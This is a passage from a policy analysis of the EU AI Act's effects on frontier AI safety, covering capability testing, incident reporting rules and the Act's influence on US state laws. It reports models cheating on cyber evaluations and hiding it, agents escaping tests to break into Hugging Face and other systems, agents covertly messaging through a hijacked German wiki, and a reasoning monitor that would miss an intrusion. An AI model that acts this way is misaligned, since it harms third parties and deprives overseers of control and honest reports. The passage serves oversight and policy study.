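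A model can score low on a capability test because the tester failed to draw out its full ability, a problem known as weak elicitation. AISI raised one leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by almost 10 percentage points just by improving the model's instructions and tools. AISI later found that giving models more computing power during a test also changes their measured capability. If testers get better every year, results over time will exaggerate how fast the models are improving.

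Cheating also inflates capability scores. Every model AISI checked for cheating in its cyber tests tried it at least sometimes, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the computer that ran the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models often didn't admit this when asked. AISI reviews transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published results, which takes time that evaluators may not have before a release.

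Realistic settings can change how models compare. On the original items in the EuroSafeAI index, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 14 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the simulated work settings, Claude's score rose and DeepSeek's fell, widening the gap to 39 points. Laboratory tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because companies may ban suspicious users, which a short test won't capture, and because an answer that breaks the rules may be wrong or useless to a beginner.

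### A test series that could detect an effect of the Act

Nobody yet runs a test series that could show whether the Act is making models safer. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there isn't even an agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models. A useful series would follow these rules:

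1. Keep a core of private tasks unchanged for several years, and report any new tasks separately.
2. Test each model twice, once with its safeguards off to measure capability and once as customers get it to measure the effort needed to break it. Also record how often it refuses legitimate requests.
3. Give testers the same tools and budget each time. When better attack methods appear, use them on an older model too, so that progress by attackers doesn't look like weaker safeguards.
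4. Test every major release, including upgrades to existing models, within a fixed number of days.
5. Include signatories and companies that haven't signed, such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek.
6. Settle the scoring before seeing any results. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, recommend fixing any weights in advance, reporting the uncertainty of every score, and marking a missing test as missing instead of as zero.

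Independent access that nobody can withdraw is the hardest condition to meet. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI often tests such models before release, but the White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share these models until American authorities had tested them (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A series of tests that depends on a company's goodwill or a foreign government's permission could miss the models that matter most.

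Testers can buy access to a released product, so nobody can easily stop them from measuring its safeguards. They still face legal risks, because trying to get harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that confidentiality agreements can prevent researchers from publishing what they find. Testing a model with its safeguards switched off requires the company's cooperation or a demand from the Commission under Article 92, and the AI Office has already struggled to get access to some models.

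Comparing each company with its own earlier models would reveal much smaller effects than comparing companies with one another. Suppose the cost of breaking safeguards typically differs tenfold between companies. With five signatories and four other companies, the signatories' safeguards would have to cost about 22 times as much to break before the difference clearly stood out from chance. If testers instead measured how much each company had improved, and improvement typically differed threefold between companies, signatories would have to improve only about 4.4 times as much as the others. The tenfold and threefold spreads are invented, so these thresholds only illustrate the advantage of having a baseline.

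A comparison with companies that refused the Code would mainly show what the Code adds. To assess the Act as a whole, testers would need to check whether the trend changed after August 2026, and whether it changed more for risks the Act covers than for similar risks it doesn't cover.

Manipulation remains a good choice for isolating the Code's effect because California's law leaves it out. Seven of the nine providers in the EuroSafeAI index also have their lowest score on manipulation, so they have plenty of room to improve. But it is the hardest of the four risks to test. When a human checked a sample of the altered items, only 67% of those on manipulation still tested the same harm as the original, compared with 79% to 96% for the other risks. The series would need better manipulation tests before it began, because replacing them halfway through would make the earlier and later results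 impossible to compare.

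## Reported and undisclosed incidents

Incidents show what a model has already done to real people and systems, whereas tests measure what it could do. Outsiders see only the incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so they never know the true number. Good oversight can lead people to notice a larger share of incidents and report more of those they notice, even as it reduces the danger.

### What counts as a serious incident

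The Act's definition, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

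The provider must report such incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 55 gives no number of days for this, but the Code does, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
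| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A provider has twice as long to report a death as a cyber breach, so the deadlines seem to reflect how fast damage can spread more than how serious it is. Each deadline runs from when the provider learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. A company that monitors its models badly can therefore report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

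The first report gives the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the provider's response. Until the incident is resolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks, with a root cause analysis when it has one. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).

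The definition fits frontier models awkwardly. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that the definition covers only harm that has already happened, although the rest of the law is about risk, and that it refers to AI systems, although the Act also regulates models. If a model escapes from a test without doing measurable damage, its provider may not have to report it. The Code narrows this gap by setting a separate reporting deadline for cyber breaches, but the Act's list of harms does not mention them. More guidance would help, but the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents deals with high-risk systems and leaves out the duty in Article 55.

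### Confidential reports and public disclosure

The AI Office treats incident reports as confidential, so a provider can fully meet its reporting duty without the public hearing of the incident. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies more willing to report, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that nobody yet knows whether the principle will hold in practice.

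In a confidential report, the AI Office can ask for details that would help attackers or embarrass a victim if published. A public account lets other developers check whether the same thing has happened to them, and lets outsiders judge whether the company's version is plausible.

The Office also has three channels that don't depend on the provider's honesty, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026):

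| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | Alleged breaches by providers of AI systems that the Office supervises |
| Whistleblower Tool | People who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models | Possible breaches of the Act |
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build systems on someone else's model | Alleged breaches by the model's provider |

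The Whistleblower Tool matters most for undisclosed incidents, because a developer's staff may be the only people who know that a model escaped. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended such a channel, with anonymous reporting and the same rights for whistleblowers as national channels provide, including response deadlines. The Code mentions a ban on retaliation only as one of several example signs of a healthy risk culture.

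### The incidents of summer 2026

**OpenAI and Hugging Face.** Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. It had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to steal the answers to the test (OpenAI, 2026).

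The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day that its models were probably involved, and publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

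OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, which had left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation.

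In the most serious case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in its first search. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

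**The German wiki.** OpenAI's agents also took over DseWiki, a largely dormant German website for programmers, to leave messages for one another. The software developer Simon Willison dates the first posts to 24 May. A human moderator noticed them on 2 June and removed them as spam, but the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. Outside researchers found the activity in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI agents, and gave their findings to Reuters. OpenAI confirmed the case on 5 September.

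| Incident | When it took place | Who noticed first | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 16 July, and 21 July for OpenAI's role |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | Anthropic, August | September |
| German wiki | 24 May to 2 July | A moderator, 2 June | Early September |

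### How Brussels learned of them

The Next Web reported that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained about the Hugging Face case, saying "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Foo (2026) reported that, according to Commission officials, both companies had briefed the Commission before going public. These accounts are compatible because providers report to the Commission, which is not obliged to pass confidential briefings on to members of Parliament.

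The dates allow a rough check against the Code's five-day limit for reporting cyber breaches. OpenAI linked its models to Hugging Face on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July. If OpenAI told the Commission before its announcement on 21 July, it was early. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by 24 July, so its report would have been due by 29 July. The Commission heard before 30 July, so Anthropic may have met the deadline or narrowly missed it. However, the officials described informal contacts, and a briefing may not include everything the Code requires in a first report.

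All this assumes that the reporting duty applied despite the Act's exemption for research and testing. Unlike cep, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, but it adds that future incidents may not be.

OpenAI did file a formal report on the wiki case. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but would not give the filing date, according to Euronews (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI's leaders had known of the case for weeks before the company spoke about it. If OpenAI filed during those weeks, the Act gave the regulator information that the public did not have. A report filed only after journalists had the story would be much weaker evidence that the reporting duty works.

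### Detection, disclosure and prevention

A company can be good at finding incidents, at telling people about them or at stopping them, without being good at the other two.

Detection was slow in most of these cases. OpenAI's monitoring took about a week to detect the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic found its April incident after three months and its January incident after seven, and the two victims it managed to reach in July had noticed nothing. Providers can't report an incident, even when they have a duty to, if neither they nor the victim knows about it.

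Detection was harder because Anthropic and its testing partner shared responsibility. Neither knew that the machines were online, and each could have checked the records more closely. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules based on disclosure by providers work poorly for AI agents because several companies may each hold part of the evidence.

**Disclosure** was faster once the companies knew. OpenAI went public two days after its alert about the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic six days after identifying its first three incidents. The wiki case was much slower, although the accounts of it conflict. The Next Web calls it a failure of detection because outsiders found it. But if OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks by 5 September, they may well have known before the researchers did, which would make it a failure of disclosure. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had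 acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents.

On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman reported that researchers had found more than ten other websites that the agents had used in similar ways (*OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*). The same month, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not formally reported another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it.

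These cases became part of the American debate over whether reporting should be compulsory. Fortune (2026) reported that the New York politician Alex Bores asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. If it had, that would suggest companies are more likely to answer when the law requires it than when they are only asked.

Public disclosure also improved detection elsewhere. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and says the announcement prompted it. A confidential report to the AI Office would have had this effect only if the Office had warned other developers. The Office could do this without naming the company, for example by asking every provider of a systemic-risk model to check whether its test machines can reach the internet.

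**Prevention** failed at OpenAI even though its staff had seen several warnings. In May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of part of the test environment. They took that part offline and made repairs, and OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July. The next day agents escaped by another route. The company acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a quicker response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

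Anthropic has since published some evidence about prevention. In a simulated version of one of the intrusions, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also says that its new live monitors reliably detect such behaviour. But a separate monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the newer models may behave differently outside a simulation.

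### Why reports can rise while incidents fall

A simple formula separates the things that a count of reports combines:

reports = true incidents × share detected × share of detected incidents reported

In the invented example below, oversight works. Developers have fewer incidents, notice more of them and report more of what they notice.

| | True incidents | Share detected | Share reported | Reports |
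|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| After | 14 | 0.7 | 0.8 | about 8 |

Reports rise from two to eight while incidents fall by 30%, so someone who looked only at the reports would conclude that AI had become four times as dangerous. If the two rows were swapped, the fall in reports from eight to two would look like a success, even though incidents had risen by 43%.

For example, Anthropic's search raised the number of known break-ins by its models from zero to three and then to four over about a month. All four had happened before the search began, so only the share detected had changed.

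The AI Act is likely to affect detection and reporting before it affects the number of incidents, because a company can improve its monitoring and paperwork faster than it can make a model safe. If the Act works, reports should therefore rise in the first years. They would also rise if models were becoming more dangerous, so a rise is only weak evidence for either explanation.

One way to estimate the true number of incidents is to compare two independent searches. Suppose a provider reports eight incidents to the AI Office. Outside researchers, working without the provider's list, find six, three of which the provider had reported. The provider reported half of the incidents the researchers found. If it also reported half of all incidents, the true total would be about 16.

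The estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If both tend to find the most conspicuous incidents, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Incidents that leave no trace outside the company will also be missing from the researchers' list. Even so, the AI Office could pay for searches like the one that uncovered the wiki case and compare the results with its confidential reports to estimate how much providers leave out.

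### Why severe incidents are too rare to show a trend

Even a perfect count of severe incidents would vary by chance from year to year. Suppose the world averaged 4 a year before the Act and 2.8 afterwards, a fall of 30%. About 31% of years after the fall would still have four or more incidents, so one bad year would be weak evidence about the Act's effect.

Statisticians usually want a test with no more than a 5% chance of finding a change that isn't there (the significance level) and at least an 80% chance of finding one that is (the power). For events that occur independently at a steady rate, the time needed is roughly:

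years needed before and after = 7.85 × (old rate + new rate) ÷ (old rate − new rate)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance and power. For a fall from 4 to 2.8, the formula gives 7.85 × 6.8 ÷ 1.44, or about 37 years.

| Average incidents a year | Size of the fall | Years of data needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| From 4 to 2.8 | 30% | about 37 |
| From 4 to 1 | 75% | about 4.4 |
| From 40 to 28 | 30% | about 3.7 |

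If there were 4 severe incidents a year at the start, the rate would have to fall by far more than 30% for the effect to show within a few years. When the Commission evaluates the AI Office in August 2028, it will have only two years of data from the enforcement period and poor records from before enforcement began.

The situation is worse than the table suggests because incidents often share a cause. All four of Anthropic's intrusions happened in tests that the same partner built, so they provide less information than four unrelated incidents would. The incident rate would also have changed without the Act, since models are becoming more capable and more people are using them.

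If the count stays at zero, as it may for biological attacks carried out with an AI model's help, a simple rule gives the highest yearly rate that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence:

highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ years observed

The Commission's powers began four months ago, and four months without such an event would be compatible with a true rate of up to nine a year. Two years without one would lower that limit to 1.5 a year, and ten years to 0.3. Showing from the record alone that the rate was below one a century would take 300 years without an event. Nobody thinks that attacks of this kind are happening nine times a year, but the reason is other evidence, such as how hard the weapons are to make.

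### Near misses and rates of use

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses are useful because there are more of them. If they were ten times as common as severe incidents and also fell by 30%, the change would show up in under four years instead of 37.

Near misses also come early enough to act on. OpenAI had two months of them before the Hugging Face break-in. A report in late May that agents were getting onto the internet without permission would have given the AI Office a reason to ask about containment in June. The Office could not yet have compelled an answer, but OpenAI's managers would have had to prepare one. According to OpenAI, the leaders of incident response had not grasped the importance of the agents' messages by early July.

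Under the Code, providers tell the Office about near misses mostly as background in other reports. A provider must include any relevant pattern of near misses when it reports a serious incident, and it may have to update a Model Report after a near miss. Neither rule gives the Office a regular count of near misses. A separate duty to report them would need a trigger that companies would interpret the same way, such as an agent entering a system it had no permission to use, whether or not it did any damage.

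There are good arguments against such a duty. Anthropic's wide search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and it needed an AI model to go through them. If providers sent the Office even a small fraction of such cases, its safety unit of about 40 people could not read them. Companies that searched hardest would also look the most dangerous, which would discourage searching. Monthly totals in fixed categories, with full reports only for the worst cases, would give the unit less to read. If providers also had to state how many transcripts they had searched, and how, readers could take search effort into account when comparing companies.

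It is also uncertain how closely near misses track severe harm. Better containment might stop agents from escaping by accident without preventing deliberate misuse. A fall in escapes would then be good evidence about the risk of loss of control, but poor evidence about the risk of someone using a model to develop biological weapons.

Any count also needs a denominator. In its first review, Anthropic found six test runs that had broken into real systems, or about 4.3 in every 100,000. These were hacking tests without the usual safeguards, so the rate in ordinary use should be far lower, but the same calculation would let the Office compare one year with the next. For example, if incidents rose from 10 to 15 while agents' working time rose from 1 million to 3 million hours, the rate would halve from 10 to 5 per million hours, although the public would suffer 50% more incidents. The Office could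 better judge each model's safety from the rate, and the harm people face from the total. Providers have the figures on use, and the Commission can request them.

### What public records can add

Public databases of AI incidents are easy to search but unreliable for counting. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to write entries from news reports. Two entries cover only the German wiki incident, and both misdate it by at least two years. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) says it began in May 2023, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places it in spring 2024. A third entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the wiki incident with the Hugging Face break-in.

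Anthropic's first three intrusions, by contrast, share one entry, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Counting these four entries would give three for the wiki and one for three separate break-ins. Sorting them by incident date would place part of the summer of 2026 before the Act became law. News coverage also grows when the public is worried about AI, so the number of entries can rise without any change in the number of incidents. The monitor is useful for finding cases that a provider has not reported, as long as a person checks each one.

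California may offer a better count. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027. Most of the same companies are subject to both laws, so a large gap between California's total and the number of reports to the EU would be a reason to check whether some incidents had not been reported to one of the regulators. However, the two laws define incidents differently. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so its figures might not include the break-ins of summer 2026.

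## Influence on companies and laws outside the EU

California's incident reporting requirements are among a growing number of American rules that resemble the EU's. The Act may reduce risk outside Europe if it helped shape those rules or led companies to work more safely everywhere. Spillover, meaning the Act's effect on company practice or law outside the EU, can occur when a company applies a practice it adopted for the EU to all its customers, or when another legislature copies EU rules. Evidence of the first should appear in how developers treat customers outside the EU, and evidence of the second in how lawmakers wrote their bills.

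### The forecast of a Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders. The rules spread mainly because they are comparatively strict, most multinational companies cannot afford to leave the EU market, and selling the EU version of a product everywhere often costs less than making a separate one for the rest of the world.

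In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied this idea to the Commission's draft AI Act. They expected parts of the regulation to affect both products sold outside the EU (a de facto effect) and other countries' laws (a de jure effect). Four years later, much of their forecast is still untested.

| Forecast in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
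| Companies will sell some EU-compliant high-risk systems worldwide | Untested, because the main high-risk rules do not begin until December 2027 |
| The large models behind many AI products may also change worldwide | Some developers write compliance documents for several regulators, but no safeguard clearly traces to the EU |
| Other countries will adopt some EU-inspired rules, China more probably than the US | American states have passed similar laws, with little sign of copying; China has its own framework |
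| The US is unlikely to pass stricter laws than the EU | Congress has passed no frontier AI law, but Illinois is stricter on audits |
| Californian rules may influence federal ones | They have influenced other states first |

Siegmann and Anderljung also suspected that companies would apply much of the Digital Services Act only to their products in the EU. TikTok's binding promise to withdraw its rewards programme fits that view, since it covers only the EU.

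### Which safeguards a company would keep worldwide

A company that cares only about profit will keep an EU safeguard everywhere if:

cost of running a separate version > profit lost by keeping the safeguard outside the EU

Suppose, with invented figures, that maintaining a separate version costs a company €50 million a year. If including the safeguard outside the EU would reduce its profit there by €20 million, selling one version everywhere is cheaper. If customers' dislike of the safeguard would raise that loss to €80 million, the company will build a second version without it. The Brussels effect is therefore weakest for the safeguards that customers most want to avoid.

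Whether a change spreads beyond the EU also depends on when the developer makes it. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for changing a basic feature early in development, which may leave a company maintaining two sets of technology. A developer that removed weapons research from its training data only for Europe would have to train two models, whereas switching a filter on or off by country would cost much less. Some measures can't be limited to Europe. Securing a model's weights against theft or containing an escaping agent protects people outside the EU as well.

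Companies can also respond to EU law by withholding a product. Google opened its Bard chatbot to EU users in July 2023, about four months after launching it in the US and the UK, following questions from Ireland's data protection regulator. Meta's licences for the image-reading models in Llama 3.2 and for Llama 4 gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. All three launches came before the Act's duties for model providers began, and data protection law seems to have been a larger cause than the AI Act. They still show that a developer can prefer excluding Europe to changing a product worldwide.

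Such a delay does little for safety. It prevents people in the EU from misusing the model, but an attacker elsewhere can still use it against a European hospital. If a company withholds a model only in the EU, that is evidence that the law affected the company's releases there but not elsewhere.

### American state laws beside the Code

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The table draws mainly on a comparison by METR (2026). It takes New York's fines from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* and Illinois's from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of SB 315 as the state Senate passed it.

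| | EU Act and Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| Developers covered | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26, and for most duties revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Framework | Full version to the AI Office, at most a summary in public | Public | Public, with more detail | Public |
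| First incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside check | Independent experts test the model, with exceptions | None required | None required | Yearly audit of compliance |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The states let the public read what a company has promised in its framework, while the Code gives the full text only to the regulator. A state can also fine a company for breaking its own framework, but this is useful only if the framework contains real commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could comply with California's law while stating that it does essentially nothing about these risks. The company could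 also drop a promise by publishing a new policy.

New York and Illinois set a shorter deadline than the Code for reporting most harms, and all three states require a warning within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the states define incidents more narrowly. If thieves stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the Code would require a report within five days, while the state laws would generally require none. The states do ask large developers for summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models used inside the company. It is disputed how far the EU Act covers such internal use.

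**Audits.** Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats Illinois's audits as a shift from disclosure to verification. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the developer and cannot tie the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may ban copying or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

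Illinois has stricter rules than the Code on who checks a company's records. The auditor checks whether the company followed the required procedures, including its own framework, but does not have to judge whether the model is safe. A developer that promised one weak test and ran it could pass. The Code is stricter about who evaluates the model. It asks for evaluation by outside experts, recommends giving them at least 20 business days with the model before release, and asks for a new evaluation of the most capable models at least every six months.

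The maximum EU fine for a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion is $600 million, which is 200 times the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois. The state fines are too small to affect a large developer's decisions much, although a public lawsuit by a state attorney general could harm the company in other ways.

### Where the state laws came from

The clearest sign of EU influence comes from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which wrote in its analysis of SB 53 for a July hearing that the bill "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". SB 1047 was a tougher Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the working group was the expert panel he then set up. The group had pointed to the flexibility of the EU's rules on which models to cover.

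That sentence is about how a law should decide which developers to cover, and California still set a threshold ten times as high as the EU's. The California Senate Rules Committee's (2025) September analysis of the final bill did not mention the EU. The bill's sponsors traced its main duties to the panel's report and to commitments that companies had already made. When Senator Scott Wiener announced the main amendments on 9 July 2025, Encode AI (2025), one of the sponsors, named the panel as the source of the amendments. The Commission published the Code the next day. Earlier drafts of the Code were public, so the dates don't rule out influence, but the amendments cannot have copied the final text.

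Arbitrary numbers shared by two laws are evidence that one borrowed from the other. In July 2025 the Californian bill defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The committee's amendments lowered the 100 to 50 and added a revenue threshold of $100 million, a figure Anthropic had recently used. The final law raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. Illinois's law uses the same figures of 50 people, $1 billion and $500 million, which the two legislatures are unlikely to have chosen independently.

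Other accounts support the conclusion that California has influenced the texts of other states' frontier AI laws more than the EU has. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as modelled substantially on the Californian and New York laws, and the state's Senate Republicans also named those two laws as its models. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, secured amendments that brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records that Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states.

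The state laws lack most of the Code's distinctive features. None of the laws names harmful manipulation as a risk or requires a full Model Report for the regulator. Lawmakers may have considered and rejected these features, but their absence makes it less likely that the laws were copied directly from the Code.

The remaining resemblance between the state laws and the Code probably has a common cause. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found the same basic elements, including disclosure, risk assessment and mitigation, in the state laws, the Code and companies' safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. State and EU lawmakers could both have started from what leading developers were already doing. Suppose that state laws resembling the Code had a 90% chance of appearing if the EU influenced them and a 70% chance if it did not. The likelihood ratio would be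 about 1.3, and the resemblance would raise the probability of EU influence from 50% to only about 56%.

EU rules could still have helped California's SB 53 pass without visibly affecting its wording. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that once companies comply with an EU rule, complying with a similar rule elsewhere costs them less. The law firm Freshfields noted that California's requirements on risk management, documentation and incident reporting overlap with the EU's, so companies preparing for one had already done some of the work for the other. If lower compliance costs had made SB 53 easier to pass, business opposition should have softened. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet still opposed the bill in September 2025, although both represent many companies that do not build frontier models.

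### Federal bills, South Korea and the Paris Call

Congress has yet to pass a frontier AI law, but Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals that members had put forward by early December 2026. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The EU has no such requirement, so if the bill passed, its most important rule would not have come from the EU.

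South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, looks more like the EU's law. It covers both high-impact uses of AI and the most computation-heavy models, whose developers must assess and reduce risks. Its maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), so a large developer would have little financial reason to change a model because of it.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a voluntary declaration, on 9 November 2026. The signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web, the text has no deadlines or common risk limits, and the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration commits OpenAI and Anthropic to less than the Code already does.

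### Reports that several regulators could use

EU practice could also spread without anyone copying the law. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) argues that companies will adopt EU methods worldwide if doing so costs less than satisfying each country separately. A developer might write one evaluation report for the AI Office, which regulators in Tokyo or Canberra could then use instead of ordering their own tests. Christoph warns that without a common format, the EU's investment could become "an expensive island". The standard evaluation summary that Christoph proposed for Model Reports is meant to make such reuse possible.

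The argument is strongest for countries that import AI and have few testers. Christoph accepts that governments with industrial ambitions may prefer to build their own testing capacity, even if it costs more. A shared format would also spread the weaknesses of the tests, so if five regulators relied on an evaluation that missed a dangerous ability, all five would miss it.

The evidence from Illinois is mixed. Its bill lets a developer publish the required information in a larger document, such as a system card, so one document could serve several regulators. But a developer can meet the Illinois rules by following an equivalent law only if that law is federal, and the Senate's text makes no such allowance for the Code. A good indicator of Christoph's mechanism would be the number of regulators that formally accept an EU evaluation in place of their own. There is no well-known case of this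 yet.

### The case against spillover

The strongest opposition comes from Washington. *Risk without borders*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, describes a largely hands-off American policy that has included attempts to block state AI laws. After failing to persuade President Trump, the EU renewed its push for global rules in November 2026, hoping that the midterm elections had weakened him. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, adds that Virkkunen is pursuing such rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. This push suggests that the market alone is not spreading the EU's rules enough to make diplomacy unnecessary.

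The EU has also made the Act a weaker example for other countries by postponing its rules for high-risk systems shortly before they were due to begin. Elcano had warned that such a delay could damage the law's reputation. As Christoph had expected, the delay left the powers over general-purpose models intact, so foreign lawmakers interested only in frontier AI have less reason to be put off. The postponement may still suggest that EU officials doubt their own rules.

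Elcano mainly objects to the Act's content. It examined nine malicious uses of AI and found that the Act extensively covers only one, state surveillance and oppression. It also found that the Act does not directly cover four, including biological weapons and AI agents deliberately given destructive goals. The Act relies on other EU laws to deal with much of the rest, and a country that copied only the Act would not get those laws. Elcano concludes that the Act "cannot be exported in its current form".

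This is a fair criticism of the Act's text but too harsh on the frontier rules as a whole, because the Code's four listed risks include several of the dangers Elcano found missing or only partly covered. A country worried about those dangers could adopt the Code's safety chapter without the rest of the Act.

Some critics treat the Act as a warning that regulation can harm growth. Elcano traces much of the recent criticism to Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, and expects the political climate to bias any assessment of how the Act affects innovation. Foreign lawmakers may be learning from the Act even when they reject it. If one of them wrote a narrower law to avoid Europe's difficulties, the Act would have influenced that law, but nobody could detect this by comparing the texts.

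### What would show that influence abroad lowers risk

A duty copied from EU law makes people safer only if it leads a company to do something it would not otherwise have done. The sponsors of SB 53 called its requirements for large developers "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". That description may have won votes, but it implies that the law's immediate effect on safety would be small.

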